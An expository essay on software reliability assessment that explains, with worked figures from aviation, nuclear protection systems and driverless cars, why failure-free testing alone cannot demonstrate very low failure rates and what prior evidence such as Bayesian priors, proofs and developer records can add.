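# Why testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates

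## What a failure rate is and what it means to demonstrate one

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a system per unit of use, such as per hour of flight or per mile of driving. Engineers who build systems on which lives depend have to make that rate low. They also have to give other people good reason to believe that it is low, which is often harder. A system can meet its target without anyone being able to know it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argued that a team that met a very demanding target for complex software through good design would normally not know it had succeeded until the product had seen a great deal of use.

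Their example of reliability known from use is the Bell system's telephone switches in the United States. The switches were required to have no more than three minutes of downtime a year, and they reportedly met this requirement until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The evidence came from operating very many copies of the switches, so it wasn't available when the first one went into service.

The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) applies a stricter standard, under which a system of unknown dependability does not count as dependable. This is sound advice for whoever must decide whether to switch the system on, because that person has only the evidence to go by. It is an odd description of the system itself, though, since evidence about a system does not change how often it fails.

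### Failures and the units that count them

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large aircraft, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended. This includes malfunction as well as loss of function, so a brake controller has failed if it releases the brakes unprompted or if it stops working.

The words "as intended" can be read in more than one way. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landing at Warsaw aquaplaned for nine seconds before its reverse thrust came on, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The control software permitted reverse thrust only when both the left and right landing gears were compressed, which was meant to indicate that the plane was on the ground. The National Research Council points out that the software met its specification flawlessly. Anyone counting departures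 from the specification would have recorded no failure, although the crew did not have reverse thrust when they needed it. Testers therefore have to decide beforehand which events count as failures, and against what standard.

They may also need more than one rate for the same device. In the Council's example of a railway signal, a false "stop" once every 10,000 hours might be tolerable because it only delays trains. A false "go" might kill people, so the tolerable rate is once every 100 million hours.

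The unit of use depends on the job:

- Per hour suits a system in continuous control, such as an aircraft's flight controls.
- Per demand suits a system that acts only when called upon. The software that shuts down the reactor at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a target of one failure per 1,000 demands.
- Per mile suits vehicles, as in deaths per 100 million miles driven.
- Per decision suits judgments. A clerk who wrongly refuses one benefit claim in 500 has a failure rate of 0.002 per decision.

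A failure rate can look very different when expressed in another unit. A protection system that fails once per 1,000 demands and receives ten demands a year will fail on average once a century. If it instead receives a hundred demands a year, the rate per demand is the same, but it will fail on average once a decade. For flight controls, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour, because dangerous failures are most likely at take-off and landing.

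### Why software has a failure rate

Software does not wear out or break as metal parts do, so it is fair to ask how it can have a failure rate at all. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a program's faults are present from the beginning and that the program is either correct or incorrect when measured against its specification.

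The uncertainty comes from outside the program. As Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains, a program that fails once on a particular input will fail on that input every time until somebody removes the fault. What nobody can predict is when such an input will next arrive. Suppose a flight computer miscalculates whenever the altitude reading and the clock take one particular pair of values. The fault is permanent, but the crew meets it only on the rare flight when that pair comes up, and the frequency of those occasions is the failure rate. (In practice some software failures are hard to reproduce even so, because they depend on what other programs in the same computer are doing. Littlewood takes this as a further reason to use probabilities.)

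Inputs trigger some faults far more often than others. Littlewood cites E. N. Adams's 1984 data on large IBM systems, in which about a third of the faults would each appear about once in 5,000 years of running. Faults in the most troublesome class appeared about every 19 months.

In Butler and Finelli's simple model of this picture, each input has the same small chance of causing a failure, and the failure rate per hour is that chance multiplied by the number of inputs per hour. Flight software may process ten inputs a second or more. At ten a second, meeting a target of one failure per billion ten-hour flights requires fewer than three failures per million billion inputs.

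### Testing, conditions of use and confidence

Black-box testing means judging a system only by its outputs on test inputs. For example, a tester might feed a flight computer 10,000 simulated landings and check only the commands that come out.

Engineers can learn a lot about a physical structure from a few tests, because it behaves similarly under similar conditions. A beam that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Software lacks this continuity, so a program may give the right answer for 9 and 11 but the wrong one for 10. A correct output for one input is therefore weak evidence about nearby inputs, and testers have to treat their tests as a sample and count the failures.

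The sample has to resemble the mix of situations that the system will meet in use. The guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable in that rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where the old assumptions about its surroundings no longer held, and the system failed catastrophically. Road deaths vary with conditions too. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island and 1.59 in New Mexico. Drivers, roads and vehicles all differ between the two states, so no single cause explains the gap, but a safety record from one would be a poor guide to the other.

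Even a perfectly representative sample can only support a limit on the failure rate, with a stated level of confidence. An upper bound at 95% confidence is computed by a method whose bounds fall below the true failure rate in at most 5% of repeated tests. If a manufacturer reports such a bound of one failure per 10,000 hours for a pump, the 95% describes how reliable the method is over repeated tests, not the probability that this pump's failure rate is at or below the bound.

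Littlewood and Strigini find this way of speaking contrived because it relies on experiments that nobody performed. They prefer Bayesian statistics, which yields a probability for the rate itself. This requires a prior, the probabilities an assessor gives to possible failure rates before seeing the test results. They say the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is extremely strong.

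### Where the target of one in a billion comes from

The best-known target for a very low failure rate is one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. The FAA traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British aviation authority began with an estimate of one severe accident from all causes per million flying hours. It guessed that about 10% of those accidents came from the design of the aircraft's systems, and reasoned that all the systems in a new design should together cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million hours.

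To check that total, the authority would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, which it thought impractical. Instead, it assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, which are states caused by one or more failures. Such a state would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The authority divided the total equally among the conditions, giving each a rate of one per billion hours. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, a European advisory text with the same derivation, describes the assumption of 100 conditions as arbitrary.

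The figure is thus one share of a rough safety budget, and the FAA does not treat it as a forecast or a goal for accident rates. A calculated result below one in a billion does not satisfy the agency if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Designers must also assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however unlikely, and must keep such a failure from being catastrophic.

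Littlewood and Strigini report that the one-in-a-billion requirement did not cover software faults, and that the industry's software standard at the time set no numerical limit on software errors, on the ground that no available method could support one with enough confidence. Certification relied instead on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini object that a limit derived from a risk analysis of the whole aircraft has to cover every cause of failure, including design faults. Their objection is hard to answer, because a crash is just as dangerous to passengers whichever kind of fault causes it.

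A limit of one failure in a billion hours is less extravagant when considered over the life of a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of at least one such failure among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years at about 10%. That figure follows if each aircraft flies about 3,500 hours a year, or nearly ten hours a day, for a fleet total of 105 million hours. This is the risk from a single failure condition; if each aircraft had 100 of them, all exactly at the limit, the same fleet could expect about ten catastrophes.

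### Three bands of reliability

Butler and Finelli sort failure rates per hour into three bands, and the examples met so far fall into them as follows.

| Band | Failures per hour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low reliability | More than 1 in 1,000 | A system Littlewood describes, still failing about once in 100 hours after several hundred failures and the design changes they prompted |
| Moderate reliability | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million | False "stop" on a railway signal (1 in 10,000) |
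| Ultra-high reliability | Less than 1 in 10 million | False "go" on a railway signal (1 in 100 million); one catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft (1 in a billion); a safety-critical processor for urban trains, in Littlewood and Strigini (1 in a trillion) |

Estimates of how far driverless cars must drive to demonstrate their safety usually start from the 2013 death rate for human driving in the US, 1.09 per 100 million miles. (NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities for the First Half* of 2025 gives 1.10 for 2013.) The rate rose to 1.38 in 2021 and then fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of 10 November 2026 gives the latest official figure, an early estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. First-half rates tend to be lower than full-year rates, and the rate for the first half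 of 2025 was 1.05.

Comparing these figures with the three bands requires assuming a speed. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death per three million hours of driving. That rate is in the moderate band, roughly three times too high for ultra-high reliability. The average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The comparison is loose, because one crash can kill several people and not every death results from a driver's mistake. Still, the target for a machine that only had to match ordinary drivers on deaths would be close to the ultra-high band.

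### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on tests alone rests on five premises.

1. The required failure rate is very low. How low it should be for machines that replace people is the subject of "Whether people and AI should meet the same standard of proof".
2. The only evidence is a count of failures over a known amount of testing. "What prior evidence can add to a test record" and "Why redundancy does not remove the need to test" examine attempts to bring in evidence of other kinds.
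3. The tests match the conditions of use. "Simulation and tests concentrated on dangerous cases" covers methods that depart from those conditions on purpose and then correct for it.
4. The system does not change, either during the test or between the test and its use. "How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires" considers systems that engineers repair as they test, and "What driverless cars' record shows so far" considers a technology that changes while it is in service.
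5. The time for testing is limited. "How many miles would show that driverless cars are safer than people" compares the time needed with the time available, and the section on the cars' record turns to evidence that builds up after release.

The conclusion is that no feasible test can show, before a system goes into service, that it meets the required rate. This follows from the premises because, as a rule of thumb, it takes about 3N trials without a failure to show at 95% confidence that something fails less than once in N trials. The sections on individual people and on language models and AI agents cover how far the same premises hold for those decision-makers.

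Premises 3 and 4 make the tester's job easier. If the tests do not resemble real use, and nobody can correct for the difference, testers cannot clearly infer the failure rate in real use from the number of failures they count. If the system changes, that count may no longer apply to it. The National Research Council treats any modified system as a new one, whose evidence must be examined again. Butler and Finelli also make the tester's job easier by assuming that the chance of failure per input stays constant. If it varied during a flight, testers would have to estimate it separately for each stage, which would take even more testing.

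## How much failure-free testing a low failure rate requires

The rule of thumb comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, regardless of the results of other trials. Its chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so its chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with a failure rate of one in 1,000 therefore has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, so a failure-free run of that length is poor evidence that the failure rate is any lower than one in 1,000.

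To reach 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a limit p, the tester chooses a number of trials, n, so that a system exactly at the limit would complete them all without failure only 5% of the time. Then (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. At a limit of one in 1,000, the exact formula gives 2,995 trials. For 99% confidence, the tester replaces 0.05 with 0.01, and n rises to about 4.6/p.

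The calculation is similar for a system that runs continuously. If it fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Showing that the rate is no higher than λ therefore takes 3/λ failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 4.6/λ at 99%. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) compares these figures with the safety levels of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. For a safety function in continuous use, the lowest level allows one failure in 100,000 hours, which takes 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate at 95% confidence. The highest level allows one in 100 million hours, which takes 300 million.

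A test with failures can still give an upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is the rate at which that many failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. If the test has one failure, the expected number of failures at that rate, m, satisfies e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.7. Dividing m by the total number of hours or trials gives the bound.

| Failures seen | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Upper bound at 99% confidence |
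|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ exposure | 4.6 ÷ exposure |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ exposure | 6.6 ÷ exposure |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ exposure | 8.4 ÷ exposure |

If a pump fails once in 10,000 hours of testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 4.7 per 10,000 hours, nearly five times the observed rate.

A system can fail this test even if it is much more reliable than required. A system whose failure rate is exactly the limit, p, has only a 5% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure. One with a tenth of that failure rate passes 74% of the time, and a 95% chance of passing requires a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the limit. A manufacturer who wants to be confident of passing therefore has to build a system far more reliable than the test can show.

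### One failure in a billion hours

At the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, 3/λ is 3 billion hours, so a single machine would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure.

Testers can shorten the calendar time by running many copies at once and adding up their hours. The copies must receive different inputs, because identical software normally gives identical outputs for identical inputs, so repeating them adds no information. Even the 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example would fly only about 105 million hours in 30 years. If the system never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate at 95% confidence would be one failure in 35 million hours, still almost 30 times the required rate.

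Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation for a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, for the first failure of a system that exactly met that target. The table shows their results next to the failure-free time that the 3/λ rule gives for one failure in a billion hours.

| Copies on test | Average wait for the first failure, at one failure per 10 billion hours (Butler and Finelli) | Failure-free time needed to show less than one failure per billion hours, at 95% confidence |
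|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years | 340,000 years |
| 10 | 114,000 years | 34,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years | 3,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years | 34 years |

Flight systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli observe that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Waiting for one failure would not reliably tell a good system from a bad one. Butler and Finelli designed a test to distinguish a good system, which fails once in 10 billion hours, from a bad one, which fails once in a billion. If testers stop at the first failure and keep the risk of rejecting the good system to 5%, they will accept the bad one more than half the time. To cut the risk of accepting the bad one to about 1%, they have to wait for three failures. With 10,000 copies of the good system running, three failures would take 342 years on average.

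### Slow systems and fast tests

These times assume that an hour of use takes an hour to test. For software, the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours, and testers can quickly run years' worth of inputs through a system that receives few in normal use. Butler and Finelli kept the target of one failure in 10 billion hours, assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second, and varied how often the system receives an input in use.

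| Inputs in normal use | Average testing time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A month has about 730 hours, so for the system with monthly inputs, one failure in 10 billion hours is about one failure in 14 million inputs. Running 14 million tests at a tenth of a second each takes 16 days. Demonstrating that failure rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long, or about seven weeks, without a failure.

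Testing faster than real time is an exception to the limit because it brings the ultra-high reliability band within reach of a practical test. Butler and Finelli doubt that it helps with the systems that worry them most. A system's application determines how often inputs arrive, and flight controls need at least ten a second. Designers of real-time systems also tend to use all the available computing power, so a system with less frequent inputs usually spends longer on each one. Testers must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

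The cost of computing is less of an obstacle now than it was in 1993. Testers can run separate inputs in parallel, so 10,000 computers would cut the 31.7 years for hourly inputs to little more than a day. But testers still need to know the right answers and make artificial inputs resemble real ones (a problem discussed in "Simulation and tests concentrated on dangerous cases").

Systems that act only when called upon are good candidates for fast testing. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes plans to test the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design target was only one failure per 1,000 demands because the reactor had other defences, notably a simple backup system without software. The parties agreed that the utility's simulator could generate emergencies in realistic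 proportions and that they could judge correctly whether the software had handled each one.

The software had to handle 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence. If a real reactor needed the system once a year, collecting that many demands from operation would take 4,603 years. The regulator based the licence on qualitative arguments, not on this test, which the utility had volunteered as additional evidence.

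### When the rule holds

Independent trials are easiest to arrange when the software starts afresh each time. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the example of nuclear protection systems that return to the same starting state after every demand. Other software carries information over from earlier inputs. If it restarts at intervals, testers can treat everything between two restarts as a single trial, but this leaves fewer trials to count. Daniels and Tudor have criticised the whole practice of modelling software runs as independent trials. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) replies that their examples violate the model's conditions.

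Testers must also notice every failure. If they notice only half, a run of 3/p trials with no observed failures shows only that the failures they would notice occur at a rate below p, so the upper bound on the overall failure rate is 2p.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that test inputs occur in exactly the same proportions as inputs in real use. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The developer's operating records will usually contain no examples of this mode. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there despite its long failure-free record.

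If one input in a million is of a kind absent from the tests, those inputs alone could add a failure rate of up to one in a million. Testers with a target of one failure in a billion inputs therefore have to ensure that untested kinds of input make up no more than about one in a billion of the inputs met in use. They may not know which conditions matter. Ladkin and Littlewood mention software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite positioning signals. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working properly.

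A failure-free record can still support a claim about a new use if the customer shows that the old and new uses produce the same kinds of input equally often, which is difficult. Ladkin and Littlewood go too far when they discuss an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours on record and argue that the record could support such a claim only if exactly the same sequences of inputs occurred again. An opinion poll can predict an election in which most of the voters were never asked, as long as the people polled are typical of those who vote.

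### Repairing faults and projecting the trend

The calculation so far is for a system that does not change during the test. In practice, engineers fix faults as they find them, and ignoring the improvement seems wasteful. Analysts can fit a formula called a reliability growth model to the times between successive failures, then use it to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair and predict how the rate will change. If such a model were accurate far beyond the data, testers could stop long before completing 3/p trials.

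Littlewood and Strigini report that these models can often predict reliability accurately when the target is modest. No single model is accurate for every program, but analysts can compare several models' past predictions with what happened to learn which to trust for a given program.

Nagel and Skrivan's *Software reliability* (1982) reports a Boeing experiment in which they repeatedly corrected the same programs. According to Shape of Code's *Top, must-read paper on software fault analysis* (2018), experienced developers wrote the programs independently. The experimenters ran each program until it failed, fixed the fault, and continued until they had found a set number of faults. They then started again from the uncorrected program, 50 times in all. The repetition let them estimate how often each fault caused a failure.

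Those rates differed widely, which Nagel and Skrivan said invalidated many of the reliability models then in use. The times between failures closely followed the exponential pattern that the 3/λ rule assumes. The logarithm of the failure rate fell in nearly a straight line as more faults were corrected. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, found roughly the same line and the same wide differences between faults.

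Butler and Finelli extended this line to see when it would reach the ultra-high band. Program A1 at first failed on 98% of its inputs. By the sixth fault it was failing on about eight in 10,000, and on the fitted line each repair divided the failure rate by about four. At ten inputs a second, the line meets the target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 repairs. The 23rd fault would appear about once in 107 trillion inputs. If each test took a tenth of a second, finding that fault would take about 340,000 years.

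They repeated the calculation for the other five programs:

| Program | Each repair divides the failure rate by | Repairs needed | Time to find the last fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4.1 | 23 | 340,000 years |
| B1 | 3.8 | 25 | 330,000 years |
| A2 | 7.4 | 17 | 150,000 years |
| B2 | 37 | 9 | 45,000 years |
| A3 | 1.7 | 58 | 680,000 years |
| B3 | 3.7 | 25 | 530,000 years |

Program B2 would need only nine repairs, but testers would still spend 45,000 years looking for the last fault. Faster improvement helps only so much because testers have to wait for the program to fail before they can find that fault. They would wait 1.14 million years for a system exactly at the target to fail. Just before the last repair, the program fails more often than that, and the wait is shorter by the same factor.

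Running tests faster on a slow system does not make the method practical. Butler and Finelli considered a system with one input a minute, a target of one failure in a billion hours, and tests that ran 1,000 times faster than normal use. Finding the last fault would take between 19 and 66 years, depending on the program.

Even these results make the method look better than it is. The line for A1 is based on only six points, and the last of them is more than 200 billion times the target. The later points also fall more slowly than the line. Between the third and sixth faults, each repair cut A1's failure rate by only about a third, and at that pace the program would need more than 60 further repairs to reach the target.

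### Why later repairs bring less

Littlewood and Strigini found a similar slowdown in a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, their model put the mean time to the next failure at 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, it put the mean at 1,054 units. Nearly 12 times as much testing had produced less than a fourfold improvement. If the same relationship continued, another thousandfold improvement would require about half a million times as much testing. These figures come from one system and one model, but Littlewood and Strigini say they have consistently seen diminishing returns in their own work.

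This happens because some faults cause failures much more often than others. Engineers tend to find and remove the frequent ones early, leaving many faults that each cause failures very rarely. In Adams's IBM data, about a third of the faults would each appear once in 5,000 years of running. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduce his figures for nine products, and faults in this rarest class make up between 31% and 34% of the total in each.

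By their calculation, the rarest third of the faults causes only 0.8% of the failures that a typical user meets, while the most frequent 1.4% cause 53.7%. Removing every fault except those in the two rarest classes would prevent 97% of the failures but leave more than 60% of the faults in the software.

In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) concluded from Adams's data that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. He confused a third of the faults with a third of the failures. The third of the faults that testing would miss cause 0.8% of failures, which would hardly matter for an office program.

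A fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of running shows up about once in 44 million hours. If it caused a catastrophe every time, the system would have about 23 times the permitted failure rate of one in a billion hours. Testers would need to run the system for 15,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once.

### How a repair weakens earlier evidence

A repair changes the program, so earlier tests are evidence about a slightly different program. Most reliability growth models deal with this by assuming that every repair works, or by averaging bad repairs into the general trend. Littlewood and Strigini consider this unacceptable for safety-critical systems, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do.

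Bad repairs are common enough to worry about. Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced the failures of the nine IBM products and found that earlier attempts to fix other problems had caused most of them. These were large commercial products, and a small team working on flight software may well be more careful. Still, Littlewood and Strigini cite the same research as evidence that some large systems eventually stop improving, because each repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

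The parties to the reactor test had to decide what to do if the software failed. The regulator would not accept a system with a known fault, regardless of the statistics, so the engineers would have to repair it and test again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and require the same failure-free run as before. This would disregard the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. A system exactly at the limit of one failure per 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each run, so if its owners can keep trying, it will eventually pass by luck.

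Littlewood and Wright propose counting every demand and every failure since testing began. With one failure, 99% confidence requires 6,636 demands in total. If the software fails on the 1,000th demand, it must then handle about 5,600 more without failing, which is a longer run than the first test required. If it fails at the end of the first test, about 2,000 more are enough. Littlewood and Wright prefer a stricter rule, which requires a high probability that the software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. Under that rule, each failure makes the next required failure-free run longer than the one before, however late the failure comes.

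None of these rules assumes that removing a fault lowers the failure rate by any particular amount. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to that rate. Adams's data suggest that the contribution may be tiny. Littlewood and Wright concede that their rules are still not cautious enough, because they don't allow for a repair that makes the software worse.

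Suppose a flight computer fails after 2 billion hours without trouble, and engineers trace the failure to one line of code and correct it. The new version is probably better than the old one, but the correction could have introduced a fault that appears once in a million hours. Testers who rely only on counting failures cannot rule this out at 95% confidence until the new version has run for 3 million hours without a failure. To rule out a fault that appears once in a billion hours, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours. Carmakers face the same difficulty with every update to their driving software. To apply the old evidence to the new version, engineers need to know which parts of the program the change could affect, and they can learn that only by examining the software.

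## What prior evidence can add to a test record

Engineers who read a program can find faults that a long test would miss. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would complete 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and fail the next day. Someone checking how the program handles dates might find the fault in minutes.

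Developers judge a system by reviewing its design, inspecting its code and drawing on their experience with earlier products, as well as by how long it has run without failing. An obvious objection to the argument so far is that it leaves out this other evidence. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) accepts that nobody would develop a car without precautions that give some confidence in it before it reaches the road. But Strigini adds that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. So it matters how much confidence the other evidence can justify, and how much a test can add.

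### How far a clean test should change an assessor's mind

Littlewood and Strigini answered the second question with a Bayesian model. They assumed that the system fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour. The assessor's prior for λ is a gamma distribution, with probability density proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b, so choosing a and b is roughly like claiming to have already seen a failures in b hours. After x failures in t₀ hours of testing, the assessor updates the prior by replacing a with a + x and b with b + t₀.

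If the test had no failures, the probability that the system will run for a further t hours without one is

((b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an assessor with no prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini treated every failure rate as equally likely before testing, which amounts to setting a = 1 and b = 0. The formula then becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). Setting a and b almost to zero would let the data dominate, but when there are no failures, the resulting probabilities no longer add up to one.

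Under this formula, a system that has run without failure has only an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 95% chance of lasting another 53 hours and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An assessor who wanted an even chance of a billion more hours would first need to see a billion failure-free hours. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is unrealistic. It makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as likely as a rate between zero and one.

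Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked what a better-informed assessor would have to believe before the test. In their example, the system must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts only 1,000 hours. A prior with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2 just meets the requirement. With this prior, the test raises the assessor's probability that the system will last a million hours from 45.8% to 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the probability rises from 49.9% to 50%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an assessor who believes in a million-hour system after such a test must already have believed in it.

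After a system passes a 1,000-hour test, its chance of lasting another million hours equals the prior chance of lasting all 1,001,000 hours divided by the prior chance of lasting the first 1,000. If the assessor thought the system was as likely as not to fail the test, passing it doubles the assessor's confidence. For example, with a gamma prior on the failure rate with a = 0.1 and b = 1, the chance rises from 25% to 50%. But few people would consider putting such a doubtful system in charge of an aircraft. If the assessor is already 95% sure that the system will pass, a clean test can raise a confidence of 45% only to about 47%.

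### Where a strong prior could come from

Littlewood and Strigini also examined evidence that might justify strong confidence before testing, such as a developer's record. Suppose that all n of a developer's previous projects met their reliability targets, and that each project had the same unknown chance of success. An assessor who started with no opinion about that chance should give the next project a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten justify 92% confidence, but 99% confidence takes 98 out of 98, and few developers have completed that many flight-control systems. An assessor could start with a higher opinion of the developer's methods, but Littlewood and Strigini found little evidence behind most claims for particular methods.

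It is also hard to know which past projects succeeded. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people can know an old product survived close scrutiny and ran for a long time without trouble, but cannot be certain it was free of faults. The products that matter most here are the hardest to judge, since even 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years without a failure would not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

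Experience with earlier products helps only if the new product is similar to them. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is like building a fly-by-wire system, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Both are flight software, and the same company may build both with the same tools, but nobody has a convincing measure of how similar they are or of how much a given difference should reduce confidence.

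Engineers can reduce the differences between a new system and its predecessors by improving a trusted design in small steps and leaving each version in service long enough to build up a record. This works well for some machines. If a pump's seal keeps wearing out, engineers can fit a better one, test it harshly on its own and reasonably conclude that the pump has improved. But strengthening one part of a machine may shift the load to another that cannot bear it, and software parts interact in less obvious ways. The method is most convincing when designers keep the parts separate, for instance by running different functions on different hardware so that an error in one cannot spread to another.

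Mathematical proof looks more promising, because a proof covers every input. It can show that a program matches its specification, or that two of its parts will never wait for each other forever. People and proof-checking software make mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to reduce that problem greatly. They were more worried that a proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. The braking software in the Warsaw crash met its specification, so proving that it did would not have prevented the crash. Structural engineers allow for errors in their models by making a beam stronger than their calculations require, but software engineers have no general equivalent.

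In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no problem yet qualified. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reported that proof tools had improved. But nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Without such records, an assessor has little basis for deciding how much confidence a proof should add.

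For very small programs, engineers can test every possible input. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports a test of a control algorithm already in use, which ran 320 cases per second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs, which 32 cores could cover in less than four hours at that speed. Adding one 32-bit number would increase the time to about 1.8 million years. The method also works only if the program keeps no information from one input to the next, or if the tests cover everything it could have stored.

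An assessor can combine several kinds of evidence, and a good record followed by a long test without failures should give more confidence than either alone. Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest, because a good record gives only a moderately strong prior and a feasible test cannot strengthen it much.

### Working from a partial prior

Few experts could accurately describe their beliefs about a failure rate as a complete gamma distribution. An expert might be 99% sure that the rate is below some figure, but unable to say how the remaining 1% is spread over the higher rates. Analysts who fill in the rest with a convenient curve add assumptions that the expert never made, and those assumptions can determine the conclusion when a test has few failures or none.

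Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this problem. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Analysts then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and use the one that gives the worst result once the test evidence is included.

In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% sure that a system fails on no more than five demands in 10,000. In the worst case that fits this belief, the system has a 99% chance of failing at exactly that rate and a 1% chance of failing every time. The probability of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%, about 20 times the expert's limit of five in 10,000. To reduce this probability to one in 1,000 without testing, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure of a rate below one in 10,000.

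A short test removes most of this penalty, because a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability of failure falls to 5.7 in 10,000. More testing brings it closer to 5 in 10,000 but never below that, because the expert expressed no confidence in any lower rate.

### The chance that software never fails

To claim more, the expert has to give some probability that the system has no faults and will never fail. Bishop and colleagues think experts can defend this more easily than a claim about a tiny failure rate. An expert might argue that a program is simple, that its designers proved important parts correct, and that they may have got everything right. It is much harder to argue that a program certainly has faults but that they will make it fail only once in ten million demands.

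Suppose an assessor gives a system a 90% chance of never failing, and it then handles 1,000 demands without a failure. If the system does have faults, let q be its probability of failing on each demand. After n clean demands, the expected probability of failure on the next one is

0.1 × q(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)ⁿ)

The assessor has not specified q, so the analyst uses the value that gives the highest expected probability of failure. Before any testing, the worst case is a faulty system that fails every time, and the expected probability of failure is one in ten. After 1,000 clean demands, a high q is no longer plausible, because the system would almost certainly have failed already. A very low q would add little to the expected probability of failure. The worst value is now about one in 1,000. A faulty system with that q has a 37% chance of passing the test, so the numerator is about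 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.37, or 3.7 in 100,000. Dividing by 0.937, the overall probability of passing, gives 3.9 in 100,000.

The same formula with other priors gives these worst-case values for the expected probability of failure per demand:

| Prior chance that the system never fails | Before testing | After 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 in 10 | 1.1 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
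| 50% | 5 in 10 | 2.8 in 10,000 | 2.8 in 100,000 |
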